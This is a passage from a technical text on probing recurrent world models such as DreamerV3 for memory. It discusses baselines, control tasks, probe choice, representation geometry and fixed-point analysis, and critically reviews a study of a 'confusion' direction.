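The simplest remedy is to compare the probe's score with a no-memory baseline, which is the same kind of probe fitted to the current observation alone. In an RSSM, however, $h_t$ has received $x_{t-1}$ but not yet $x_t$. A state that stored only $x_{t-1}$ would score $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$ at lag 5, above the baseline of 0.35 from $x_t$. The baseline therefore needs both images to test for memory beyond a single frame. It also needs an encoder that preserves the relevant information. If the encoder discards the ball, the baseline will be too low, and information that was on the screen will be mistaken for memory.

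Subtracting the two scores can also underestimate memory. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that a representation may contain exactly what the baseline lacks and little else. It could then score below the baseline despite adding something new. They propose fitting one probe to the baseline alone and another to the baseline and the representation together:

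$$
\Delta(k) = R^2\big(q_{t-k} \text{ from } x_t \text{ and } h_t\big) - R^2\big(q_{t-k} \text{ from } x_t\big)
$$

In the language model ELMo, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Including the baseline in both probes gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the apparent loss between layers. Hewitt and colleagues worked with words, but their method suits $h_t$ well, since $h_t$ should not be scored lower for lacking the current image.

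A related remedy is to predict $q_{t-k}$ from the current observation, subtract the prediction, and train the probe to predict the residual. In the example, the residual at lag 5 has a variance of 0.65. If the observation and the state together explain 60% of the original variance, they explain $(0.60 - 0.35)/0.65$, or about 38%, of the residual. The probe still needs $x_t$ as an input because the residual depends on it. Otherwise, a state that contained $q_{t-5}$ perfectly but not $x_t$ would score only 0.65 instead of 1.

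The cleanest remedy is to randomise what the model has to remember. The experimenter tosses a coin to choose a red or blue ball, places it in view at the start, and then removes it. If neither the later images nor the agent's actions depend on the colour, the expected accuracy without memory is exactly 50%. A trained agent might turn left after red and right after blue, which would reveal the colour in the later images and actions, so the actions should follow a fixed script. Storing the colour must also have helped the model's predictions during training. Otherwise a low score is weak evidence about how long the model could have retained it.

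Probing for a quantity that a single image can't show gives similar protection. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider probed for velocity in a task where a cart has to swing up a pole. They report each probe's error as a percentage of that of a control probe trained on shuffled targets, so 100% means the probe is no better than the control. Two of their models, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, encode a short window of images and have no hidden state that accumulates observations. Their velocity errors were 11% and 10% with three images in the window, and about 130% with one. DreamerV3's encoder receives one image at a time, yet its velocity error was 9.5%, so its hidden state must carry information from earlier steps. That memory need not reach back more than a step or two.

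### What to compare the score with

A hidden state can beat its no-memory baseline even if training didn't teach the network to remember, because random recurrent networks also retain their inputs for a while. Testing an untrained copy of the network shows how much memory comes with the architecture. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) fitted classifiers to identify the word a fixed number of steps away from the states of trained and untrained LSTMs. The classifiers did better with the untrained networks' states than with those of any trained network.

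The trained networks were better at tagging parts of speech, so this result does not mean that training damaged them. They had presumably given up some detail about individual words to keep information more useful for their tasks. A world model that scores below its untrained copy on arbitrary details of old images may similarly have learned to discard flicker. The untrained network's score reflects information that really is in its state, so the comparison is evidence about what training changed, and a tie does not show that the trained state has no memory.

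The amount of data used to train a probe can change the conclusion. With all the labelled data, Zhang and Bowman's tagging classifiers reached 93.8% accuracy on the untrained networks and 97.0% on the best trained one. With 1% of the data, accuracy fell to 74.5% and 94.8%. They suggest that with enough examples, a classifier can recover the neighbouring words from an untrained network's state and memorise which tags go with them. A lagged-probe study should therefore repeat its comparison with probe training sets of different sizes.

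Shuffled labels test whether the probe and scoring procedure can produce good scores even when the hidden states and labels are unrelated. Each episode's hidden states are paired with another episode's labels and the probe is refitted, after which it should score at chance. Whole episodes need to be moved because shuffling individual steps would destroy the slow changes in the labels, which are one of the main sources of spurious fits. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes this control for networks that track a running quantity, such as whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. On that task, probes with shuffled label sequences scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, where guessing gives 50%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. According to *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020), randomising the representations works just as well as randomising the labels.

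Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use the same shuffled control for every world model, with the simulator's true state as its input. This provides a common scale for errors, but it can't show whether a probe has overfitted a particular model's hidden states.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced a stricter comparison. They worried that a powerful probe could learn a task by itself and merely use the representation to look up which word it was dealing with. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. Language has no such structure, so the probe has to memorise the tags. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, the results for part-of-speech tagging were:

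| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the meaningless one. Dropout, then the most common way to restrain probes, did not reliably help, but very small hidden layers did. ELMo's first layer had slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

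Selectivity is still a standard recommendation, for example in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), but it has to be interpreted differently for memory. Suppose we divide the floor into cells, give each cell a random label, and train a probe to predict the label of the cell the ball was in twenty steps ago. The probe has to memorise the labels, but it also has to extract the right cell from $h_t$, so high accuracy on this control task would itself be evidence that the state remembers the ball. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar objection for language models, disputing the assumption that accuracy on a control task comes from the probe alone. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to distrust claims about how a state encodes the past, but not a reason to conclude that the state contains no information about it. To test whether that information is present, labels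 from other episodes are the better control.

A low score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. One option is to train a supervised recurrent network of the same size on the same episodes to report $q_{t-k}$. If this network reaches an $R^2$ of 0.9 and the probe on the world model reaches 0.4, the observations contained the information, but the world model's state does not hold all of it in a form the probe can read. If both reach 0.4, the observations or the architecture may be the limit. The supervised network's score is only a practical upper bound, because its own training may fail, particularly at long lags.

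### Linear or nonlinear probes?

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Some favour linear probes because they can compute very little themselves. If a linear probe finds the ball's position, the position must already lie along fixed directions of the state, and later parts of the model could read it with a single layer of weights. The selectivity results support this view, because the large nonlinear probe could memorise almost anything but performed barely better on the real task.

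Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite policy. In their view, the purpose of a probe is to estimate the mutual information between the representation and the quantity, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For any probe $g$,

$$
I(q_{t-k}; h_t) \ \ge\ H(q_{t-k}) - H_g(q_{t-k} \mid h_t)
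$$

Here $H(q_{t-k})$ is the uncertainty about the quantity before seeing the state, and $H_g$ is the probe's average error, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. Every probe therefore gives a lower bound on the information the state holds about the quantity, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, it makes no sense to restrict the probe, and there is no difference between a probe that learns the task and a representation that encodes it.

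Pimentel and colleagues also conclude that mutual information can't distinguish a good representation from a useless one if a network gives every sentence its own representation. Processing can't add information, so a representation never contains more about a sentence than the sentence itself, and a unique representation contains exactly as much. Their proof doesn't account for the limited precision of computers. The problem is less severe for an RSSM because its limited codes and fixed-size state permanently lose some information, so the amount that remains isn't known in advance. But mutual information would still fully count a trace in the last digits of $h_t$ that no part of the model could ever use.

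*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) gives direct evidence that a recurrent network can store a sequence in a form that linear methods miss. It examines GRUs that have to repeat a list of symbols. The smallest networks, with 48 and 64 units, stored each position in the list at a different scale, like the layers of an onion. Any straight direction through the state crosses several layers, so none isolates a single position. Networks with 128 to 1,024 units stored the symbols in a separate linear subspace for each position. This is mildly reassuring for using linear methods on world models, which have hundreds or thousands of units, but images give those units far more to store than a list of symbols does.

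The choice of probe can reverse a ranking of models. In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) probed their model, LeWM, and a competitor, DINO-WM, for an agent's location in a block-pushing task. Neither model is recurrent. Linear probes had a mean squared error of 0.052 for LeWM and 1.888 for DINO-WM, but nonlinear probes had errors of 0.004 and 0.003, which put DINO-WM slightly ahead. The measure of accuracy also matters, because the linear probes' predictions correlated almost equally well with the true location, at 0.974 for LeWM and 0.977 for DINO-WM. A high correlation with a large error suggests that the predictions have the wrong scale or offset, rather than that the information is missing. Two probes also give conflicting results for the world model FloWM.

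The two camps are partly answering different questions, and usable information makes this explicit. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to a family $\mathcal V$ of allowed predictors:

$$
\begin{aligned}
H_{\mathcal V}(q \mid h) &= \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\ln f[h](q)\big] \\
I_{\mathcal V}(h \to q) &= H_{\mathcal V}(q) - H_{\mathcal V}(q \mid h)
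\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the error of the best predictor in the family. The second, called V-information, is how much lower that error is than the error of the family's best guess without $h$. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, V-information equals the mutual information that Pimentel and colleagues want to estimate. If it contains only linear predictors with Gaussian errors of fixed size, V-information equals the linear $R^2$ multiplied by the variance of $q$. Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase through computation. For example, decrypting a message creates V-information for a reader who doesn't have the key.

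The dispute is then about which $\mathcal V$ to use, and researchers have to state and justify their choice. Memory beyond the current observation can be defined as $H_{\mathcal V}(q_{t-k} \mid x_t) - H_{\mathcal V}(q_{t-k} \mid x_t, h_t)$, which the conditional probes of Hewitt and colleagues estimate. The error guarantees that Xu and colleagues prove become weaker as the family grows more complex and stronger as the data increase.

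A sensible family of probes for a world model is about as powerful as the networks that read the state inside the model. In Dreamer, the prior, the reward predictor and the policy are small nonlinear networks, so a linear probe may understate what they can extract and a very large probe may overstate it. A linear probe is still worth reporting too, because it tests a specific hypothesis about how the state encodes the past. If both probes succeed, the choice between them hardly matters. If only the nonlinear probe succeeds, the information is present and can be read with some computation, provided the controls hold. If both fail, a stronger probe might still succeed. In a small illustration of this, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the true state of a simulated cart and pole through a fixed, invertible network, which loses no information. A nonlinear probe recovered the state almost perfectly,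 but a linear probe did poorly.

### Does the code stay in place?

A memory curve uses a new probe for every lag, so it can look the same whether or not the way the state stores the information changes over time. Neuroscientists distinguish these cases with cross-temporal decoding, or temporal generalisation, in which they fit a decoder at one delay after an event and test it at all the others. The scores form a matrix with the fitting delay on one axis and the testing delay on the other. *From Thought to Action* (2025) explains, for recordings of brain activity, that a stable code produces a square of high scores because a decoder fitted at any delay works at every other. A code that changes over time produces high scores only near the diagonal, where the two delays are similar.

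A state with two entries is enough to see why. Suppose that the ball lay either on the left ($s = -1$) or on the right ($s = 1$), and that the state stores this as an arrow which turns by 9 degrees at every step:

$$
h_k = s\,\big(\cos 9^\circ k,\ \sin 9^\circ k\big)
$$

A probe fitted at delay $k$ reads along the arrow's direction at that delay, so its output at delay $j$ is $s \cos\big(9^\circ (j-k)\big)$. At delay $k$, the probe is always right. Ten steps later, the arrow is at a right angle to the probe, and the output is zero for any $s$. After twenty steps, the arrow has reversed, and the probe is always wrong. The memory curve stays at 100% throughout because it uses a new probe at every lag. Scores well below chance away from the diagonal are therefore a sign that the code has rotated, not that the information is lost.

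The test works best with a single cue followed by a delay. With a stream of unrelated inputs, one fixed readout cannot return the inputs from both five and ten steps ago, because it produces only one value per step. The network has to move old items away from new ones or keep them in separate places. The chain of units passes each input along, so its code moves even though no information is lost. Brains may do something similar with speech. *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches* (2026) reports moving codes for phonemes, syllables and words, and suggests that the movement keeps successive sounds from interfering with each other.

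The activity of single units can change while the population's code for a memory stays the same. *"What" x "When" working memory representations using Laplace Neural Manifolds* (2024) describes prefrontal neurons whose activity varies widely during a delay, while a subspace of the population's activity represents the remembered stimulus stably. The trained recurrent networks in *Understanding the computation of time using neural network models* (2019) encoded the passage of time and the remembered content along nearly perpendicular directions, so one fixed readout could also recover their content at different times.

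Poor generalisation from a single delay does not prove that no stable code exists. A probe fitted at delay 5 was not trained on the changes that come later, and it may rely on directions that work only at that delay. A useful extra test is to fit one probe to all delays together. If this probe is as accurate as the separate probes, the state has a common readout. Partial generalisation is normal, and the tutorial *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016) notes that accuracy usually declines gradually as the test time moves away from the training time.

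Whether the code moves matters for a world model because the networks that read its state have fixed weights. A policy can read a stable code the same way after five steps or fifty. If the code moves, the policy must also work out how much time has passed, or the recurrent update must return the information to a readable position at the right moment. Separate probes for each lag can therefore give a high memory curve for information that the policy cannot read when it needs it.

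## What do the shape and dimension of the hidden-state space reveal?

Geometric measures need no labels, whereas a probe can test only for a quantity that the researcher has thought of and has labels for. The researcher treats each saved hidden state as a point, with one coordinate per unit, and measures how many dimensions a cloud of thousands of these points fills, in which directions it extends and which points lie close together. On their own, these measures are weak evidence of memory, because the cloud's shape depends on both the agent's past and its present surroundings. They are more useful for finding out how the state arranges information, which affects what probes and planners can extract from it.

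### How many dimensions does the state use?

Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the cloud varies most. The first principal component $u_1$ is the direction of greatest variance, $\lambda_1$. The second is the direction of greatest variance at a right angle to the first, and so on. The participation ratio converts the variances into an effective number of dimensions:

$$
\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}
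$$

Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a ratio of $36/18 = 2$. The ratio is $N$ if all $N$ variances are equal, and close to 1 if one variance is much larger than the rest combined.

The chain of 100 units that stores its last 100 inputs has a participation ratio of 100 when the inputs are independent, so in that case dimension measures memory. But a network that encodes a complicated new image at every step and retains nothing could have the same ratio. A memory can also have almost no effect on the participation ratio. Suppose a state varies in ten directions with variance 1, and an eleventh direction encodes only the ball's side, as +0.1 or −0.1. A probe could read the side perfectly, but this direction raises the ratio only from 10 to 10.02.

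Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point within its own neighbourhood of the cloud, even if the cloud is curved. Suppose that the state encodes the agent's heading $\theta$ in ten entries:

$$
h = (\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ \cos 2\theta,\ \sin 2\theta,\ \dots,\ \cos 5\theta,\ \sin 5\theta)
$$

If all headings are equally common, the ten entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the participation ratio is 10. But the states lie on a single closed curve, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1.

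Estimates of intrinsic dimension rely on distances between neighbours. One simple method uses the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the cloud has dimension $d$ and roughly constant density at that scale, $(r_1/r_2)^d$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average of $\ln(r_2/r_1)$ is then $1/d$, so for $n$ points the estimate is

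$$
\hat d = \frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\big(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i}\big)}
$$

In recordings of hidden states, a point's nearest neighbours are often the states one step before and after it. These neighbours distort the estimate of dimension unless the researcher excludes them.

A hidden state needs five coordinates to track the agent's position and heading, as well as the position of a ball on the floor. A reliable intrinsic-dimension estimate of three would suggest that the ball's position is missing. But discrete memories don't raise the intrinsic dimension. If the state also stores whether the ball is red or blue, the cloud of hidden states splits into two sheets, each with the same dimension as before. The cloud's overall shape can also be informative, for example if it resembles the simplex that belief states occupy or clusters around attractors.

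### How training on prediction changes the shape

In *Predictive learning as a network mechanism for extracting low-dimensional latent space representations*, Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues (2021) measured both kinds of dimension in a recurrent network of 500 units. A simulated agent moved at random through a square arena with coloured walls. Five sensors reported the distance and colour of the wall ahead, and the network learned to predict the next readings from the current ones and the agent's move.

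During training, the participation ratio rose, while five estimates of intrinsic dimension stayed level or fell. By the end, the participation ratio was about 3.5 times the intrinsic dimension. Recanatesi and colleagues explain that the network has to represent varied observations, which spreads its hidden states over many directions, but the agent's situation depends on only three variables, two for position and one for heading. After training, the first three principal components encoded position and the next two encoded heading, together accounting for 46% of the variance. These five components had lost most of their information about the walls' average colour.

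A smaller example from the same work explains why prediction can have this effect. A network sees five cards and a move, and has to predict the next five cards. Each set of cards belongs to one of 25 places on a grid, but the cards were chosen at random and give no clue to the layout. The hidden layer computes $\tanh(w_s + w_a + b)$, with one learned vector $w_s$ for each place, another, $w_a$, for each move and a constant vector $b$. The network has to predict the same cards whether the agent moves north from place $s$ or stays put at the place $s'$ just north of it. Training tends to give both cases the same hidden vector, which requires

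$$
w_{s'} - w_s = w_{\text{north}} - w_{\text{stay}}
$$

The right-hand side is the same for every place, so each step north shifts the network's representation by the same vector. The representations of the 25 places therefore form a grid.

This kind of map did not appear when Recanatesi and colleagues trained recurrent networks to reproduce the current readings instead of predicting the next ones. An RSSM trains on both tasks, so the result does not settle what shape to expect in Dreamer. How far ahead a network predicts may also matter. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) studies how this distance, along with network depth and the course of training, biases what such networks learn.

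In the same comparison, intrinsic dimension was lower in the predictive networks, although the same three variables generated the readings for both groups. Recanatesi and colleagues attribute the difference to smoothness, because the estimators give a higher dimension for a crumpled surface than for a smooth one. Two models with different intrinsic dimensions may therefore store the same number of variables.

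These results show that the network represented the agent's position, but not that it stored past positions. Decoding worked best for the position one step ahead, and the error grew symmetrically for earlier and later positions. A state containing only an estimate of the next position would produce much the same pattern of errors, because an agent's position is about as strongly correlated with its past positions as with its future ones.

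### Comparing directions and whole representations

To find out whether a direction $v$ of length 1 lies among the first $k$ principal components, one can measure the angle between $v$ and the subspace they span:

$$
\theta = \arccos \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} (u_i^\top v)^2}
$$

An angle of 0° means that $v$ lies inside the subspace, and 90° means that it is perpendicular to the subspace. Two subspaces have several such angles between them. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of $U^\top V$, where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the first and second subspace, respectively. As a baseline, a random direction in a 256-dimensional space has on average $50/256$, or about 20%, of its squared length in any given 50-dimensional subspace, which corresponds to an angle of about 64°.

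Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two entire sets of hidden states recorded on the same episodes, for instance from two different models. If $X$ and $Y$ contain one state per row, and each column has an average of zero, the linear version is

$$
\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}
$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if the two clouds differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale. For the arrow that turns by 9 degrees per step, CKA between any two delays is therefore 1, although a probe fitted at one delay fails at others.

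Like the participation ratio, CKA gives most weight to directions with large variance. Deleting the last component of the cloud with variances 4, 1 and 1 gives a reduced cloud whose CKA with the original is $\sqrt{17/18} \approx 0.97$, even if the deleted component held everything the state retained about the ball.

Refitting the probe on the leading components alone tests more directly whether they contain a particular piece of information. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *State of Mind* with a world model of brain activity in people watching films. The model, which is not an RSSM, computes a state with 2,048 entries from the last three minutes of brain scans, then advances it step by step using features of the film. A probe refitted on 12 principal components achieved half of the full probe's score for predicting the next minute of brain activity, and one refitted on 96 achieved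 90%.

Another test comes closer to measuring memory. It scores how well the state predicts the difference in a person's brain activity between two viewings of the same film. The film cannot explain that difference, so the model has to use what it has inferred from earlier scans. Reaching 90% of the full score took 128 components. The leading 32 components explained 4.0% of the variance, compared with 1.5% for a random 32-dimensional subspace.

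Both full scores were low, at 16.0% of the variance for the prediction test and 5.5% for the comparison of viewings, so "90%" means 90% of a small amount. The leading components' success was also to be expected, because the probe had to predict activity across the whole cortex, the same kind of data from which the model computes its state. That reason does not apply to a single remembered fact, such as the ball's side.

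### Are nearby hidden states nearby in the world?

The simplest measure of the difference between two hidden states $h$ and $h'$ is the straight-line distance $\lVert h - h' \rVert$. If the cloud of saved states is curved, the distance along it may be more meaningful. Connecting each saved state to its nearest neighbours and finding the shortest route from $h$ to $h'$ through the resulting network gives an estimate of this distance. On a circle of radius 1, opposite points are 2 apart in a straight line but about 3.14 apart along the circle.

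*Latent geometry of world models* (Černý, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Charles University in Prague, examined distances between the hidden states of DreamerV1, the first Dreamer agent, on maze tasks. In simple grid mazes, the hidden state $h_t$ encoded the agent's position almost linearly, but the straight-line distance between two states did not reliably indicate the true distance in the maze. At the scale of PointMaze, a more demanding set of mazes, the relationship between the two distances largely disappeared. The states still reflected closeness in time, and Černý used this to guide exploration without access to the true map.

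An almost linear code for position can coexist with poor distances for at least two reasons. One is the walls. Even a perfect floor plan places the two sides of a wall next to each other, although the walk between them may be long. The other is that $h_t$ also contains much besides position, and all of it contributes to the distance. If $c_j$ and $c'_j$ are the coordinates of two independently drawn states along principal component $j$, then

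$$
\lVert h - h' \rVert^2 = \sum_j (c_j - c'_j)^2, \qquad \mathbb E\big[(c_j - c'_j)^2\big] = 2\lambda_j
$$

If the components that encode position have 2% of the total variance, they contribute only 2% of the average squared distance between hidden states. A probe can compensate by giving these components large weights, but the distance formula weights all components equally.

*Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost and colleagues, 2026) uses this decomposition to explain results from two non-recurrent models, LeWM and DINO-WM. Probes recovered most of the task-relevant variables accurately from both models. But across five tasks, the rank correlation between distances in the model and distances in the task ranged from 0.00 to 0.52 for LeWM and from 0.46 to 0.85 for DINO-WM. Training LeWM to make its distances match those in the task improved planning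 success on all five tasks. Training it to make the same variables easier to decode gave less consistent gains.

Distances matter in these models because the planner chooses actions by how close the predicted state is to a goal state. Dreamer instead chooses actions with a neural network that can weight the entries of the state differently, so the distortions Černý found need not make it act badly. They are still a problem for anyone who uses distances between hidden states to judge what the model remembers, because two states that differ only in the ball's position may be very close together.

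Xia, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Cloning Deterministic Worlds*, arguing that geometry is the main obstacle to accurate long-range prediction. In a simple 3D environment, a model that worked with the agent's true position and heading kept its errors near zero, while errors grew quickly in an otherwise identical model that used learned image codes. This comparison does not isolate the effect of geometry, because the true coordinates also contain information that a single image may lack. The gap narrowed when they added a training term that pulls together states from the same stretch of a trajectory and spreads the rest apart, which is better evidence for their claim.

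The temporal structure in DreamerV1 may not be learned, because gates near 1 keep successive states close together regardless of what the states contain. An untrained copy of the network would show how much of the structure comes from the gates.

### A direction that tracks recent errors

*Reading the Room* (Aadithiyan, 2026) reports a memory that an analysis of leading components would supposedly miss. The experiments used small DreamerV3 models with 256 units in $h_t$, trained on three simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, moving an arm to a target and swinging up a pendulum. The observations were short lists of numbers, not images. A linear probe on the frozen model's $h_t$ learned to predict whether the KL divergence at the current step was above its median, meaning that the observation was more surprising than usual.

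The probe's output depended on more than the current step. Aadithiyan compared it with a discounted count of recent surprising steps:

$$
C_t = \sum_{i \ge 0} \gamma^i\, \mathbb 1\big[\mathrm{KL}_{t-i} > \text{median}\big]
$$

The indicator $\mathbb 1[\cdot]$ is 1 for a surprising step and 0 otherwise. On the cart-and-pole task, the count explained 80% of the variance in the probe's output at $\gamma = 0.95$ (a half-life of about 13 steps), while the current KL divergence alone explained 52%. Aadithiyan calls this running summary of errors "confusion". No term in the training loss explicitly requires it.

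The result could arise without a stored history of errors. A pole, for example, may move fast for many steps and be hard to predict throughout, so its current motion alone would indicate that recent errors were probably high. Ruling this out requires a no-memory baseline, which the paper does not report.

Aadithiyan's main control tested whether the probe detects anything besides the current KL divergence. Aadithiyan grouped states with similar KL divergence and, within each group, compared those with the highest and lowest reconstruction errors. On the cart-and-pole task, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.72, meaning it scored a randomly chosen high-error state above a randomly chosen low-error one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that it does detect something else. But on that task, reconstruction error correlated more strongly with the pole's angular velocity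 (0.50) than with the discounted count (0.40), so the pole's motion could explain this result too.

The comparison method was an ensemble of five world models, whose disagreement normally signals unfamiliar inputs. The abstract describes its score as "below chance", but the results report 0.550, slightly above chance, so the ensemble was nearly uninformative on this test rather than misleading.

Results on the other tasks were mixed:

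| | Cart and pole | Arm | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance in probe output explained by the count | 80% | 26% | 86% |
| AUROC with KL divergence matched | 0.72 | 0.62–0.67 | 0.32–0.40 |
| Recall compared with using reconstruction error | +0.04 | −0.08 | +0.30 |
| Recall compared with using the previous step's KL | −0.01 | +0.27 | −0.03 |

The last two rows give recall, the share of highly surprising steps that the agent catches when it may check a real observation on 30% of steps and otherwise relies on the model's predictions. On two of the three tasks, the previous step's KL divergence worked about as well as the probe or slightly better. The probe helped most on the arm task, where the count explains the probe's output worst, so its advantage there must come largely from something other than the count.

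Aadithiyan attributes the pendulum's reversed AUROC to a negative correlation between reconstruction error and the count among states with similar KL divergence. This correlation was −0.12 for the pendulum, but it was also negative (−0.09) for the arm, whose AUROC stayed above 0.5, so the explanation fits only two of the three tasks. The pendulum's scores also varied more than the range in the table, and one of the four training runs scored 0.496.

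### Where the probe looks and where the signal lies

Aadithiyan reports that the "confusion" direction lies 88.2° from the subspace of the top 50 principal components, and concludes that any method based on variance would miss it. The paper does not explain how it obtains this direction, but the direction appears to be the probe's weight vector. If so, the angle may reflect the probe more than the hidden state.

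Suppose that a state has two uncorrelated entries, with variances of 100 and 1 within each class, and that the average states of the two classes differ by $d = (1, 1)$. The signal lies at 45° to both axes. The best linear probe has weights

$$
w \propto \Sigma^{-1} d = \begin{pmatrix} 1/100 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}
$$

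where $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each class. These weights lie 89.4° from the high-variance axis. The probe almost ignores the first entry because it is noisy, although the signal is just as large there as in the second.

The same effect could explain the reported angle. If the signal were spread evenly over all 256 components, and the top 50 had 16 times the variance of the others, the best weights would lie 88.2° from the top 50. The signal itself would lie 64° from them, no further than a random direction. Aadithiyan's probe includes a penalty on large weights, which reduces the weights' tilt away from the top 50.

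Haufe and colleagues described this problem for brain recordings in 2014. Weights can even fall on an entry that contains no signal. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives the example of one measurement that equals the target minus some noise and another that equals the noise. Adding them predicts the target perfectly, so both receive the same weight, but the second is unrelated to the target. The remedy, which *Real-time synthesis of imagined speech processes from minimally invasive recordings* applies to speech decoding, converts the weights into an activation pattern:

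$$
a = \frac{\Sigma_h\, w}{\mathrm{Var}(w^\top h)}
$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of the recorded states. The pattern $a$ shows how each entry varies with the probe's output. In the example with variances of 100 and 1, it points along $(1, 1)$, the true direction of the signal. Aadithiyan gives the angle for the "confusion" direction but no such pattern.

Forcing the GRU's update gate to fixed values between 0.5 and 0.99 changed the angle by only 1.29°, which argues against a saturated gate. Each quarter of the units supported a probe almost equally well, which argues against a single specialised block of units. Neither result addresses the tilt, because a probe's weights can tilt towards low-variance directions with or without a saturated gate or a specialised block.

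The paper also states that the direction has "only 9% of its own variance" inside the top 50 components, but doesn't define this share. It plausibly means that these components supply 9% of the variance in the probe's output, since components with very large variance can contribute noticeably even with tiny weights. It cannot mean the share of the direction's squared length, which is only 0.1% at an angle of 88.2°. One could easily test the claim that variance-based methods would miss the signal by refitting the probe on the top 50 components alone, as Wei and colleagues did for their model. If the refitted probe still performed well, the claim would be wrong.

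### What the edits changed

Aadithiyan also edited the hidden state to test whether the model uses this direction. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the edit was

$$
h'_t = h_t - (h_t^\top v)\, v
$$

Removing the hidden state's component along $v$ lowered the probe's score by 0.586, far more than removing any of 50 random directions did. But if $v$ is the probe's weight direction, this edit removes the only component the probe uses and gives every state the same score, regardless of how the model uses the information. Random directions have little effect because, in 256 dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular to $v$. Replacing the component along $v$ with its value from another real state lowered the score by 0.761, but this edit also directly changes the probe's input.

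In another test, the edit changed the decision to check a real observation in about 82% of cases, compared with 25% for edits along random directions. That decision comes from applying a threshold to the probe's score, so the result is not independent evidence about the model's behaviour. The effect was also clear in only three of five separately trained models.

The later effects are more informative because the edited state passes through the model's own update. The change in the probe's score was 81% of its original size after one step, 60% after five and 50% after ten. After the initial drop, it shrank by about 5% per step on average, which matches the discounted count's decay factor of 0.95. This is good evidence that the model carries information along this direction for at least ten steps. It does not show that any other part of the model uses that information, since a slowly fading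 unit would preserve an edit in the same way even if nothing else used it.

Removing the "confusion" direction had no more effect than removing a random one on two measures that did not depend on the probe: how far the model's imagined future drifted from the real one, and how well the decoder reconstructed the next observation. Next-step prediction error also showed no clear effect in any of the five models. Aadithiyan accepts that the direction does not drive short-term prediction accuracy but still calls it "causally load-bearing", a claim these results do not support.

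## Which dynamics keep information from fading?

Aadithiyan's edits to a DreamerV3 state faded by about 5% per step. A rate like this depends on how the network's update affects small changes in the state, which researchers can calculate from the trained weights. The standard method, which Sussillo and Barak developed in 2013, searches for hidden states that the update barely changes, because information stored near such a state can last. The version described here follows *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues, 2019).

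### Finding the slow points

Write the network's update as $h_t = F(h_{t-1}, v_t)$ and hold the input at a constant value $v^*$. One then looks for hidden states that minimise

$$
q(h) = \frac{1}{N}\,\lVert F(h, v^*) - h \rVert^2
$$

which measures how far a single update moves the state. The search starts from many states that the network visited on real data. It adjusts the state by gradient descent and leaves the weights alone. A state with $q = 0$ is a fixed point, and one where $q$ is very small is a slow point.

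Close to a fixed point $h^*$, the update is approximately linear:

$$
h_t - h^* \approx A\,(h_{t-1} - h^*) + B\,(v_t - v^*)
$$

The Jacobians $A$ and $B$ contain the derivatives of $F$ with respect to each entry of the state and the input, respectively. If a small displacement from $h^*$ lies along an eigenvector of $A$, each step multiplies it by the eigenvalue $\lambda$, so its time constant is $-1/\ln|\lambda|$ steps. An eigenvalue of 0.9 gives about 9.5 steps, 0.99 about 100 and 0.999 about 1,000. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs and rotate the displacement as well as shrinking it.

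The eigenvectors determine what the network stores. With $v^* = 0$, an input $v$ from $k$ steps ago contributes

$$
A^k B v = \sum_a \lambda_a^k\, r_a\, \big(\ell_a^\top B v\big)
$$

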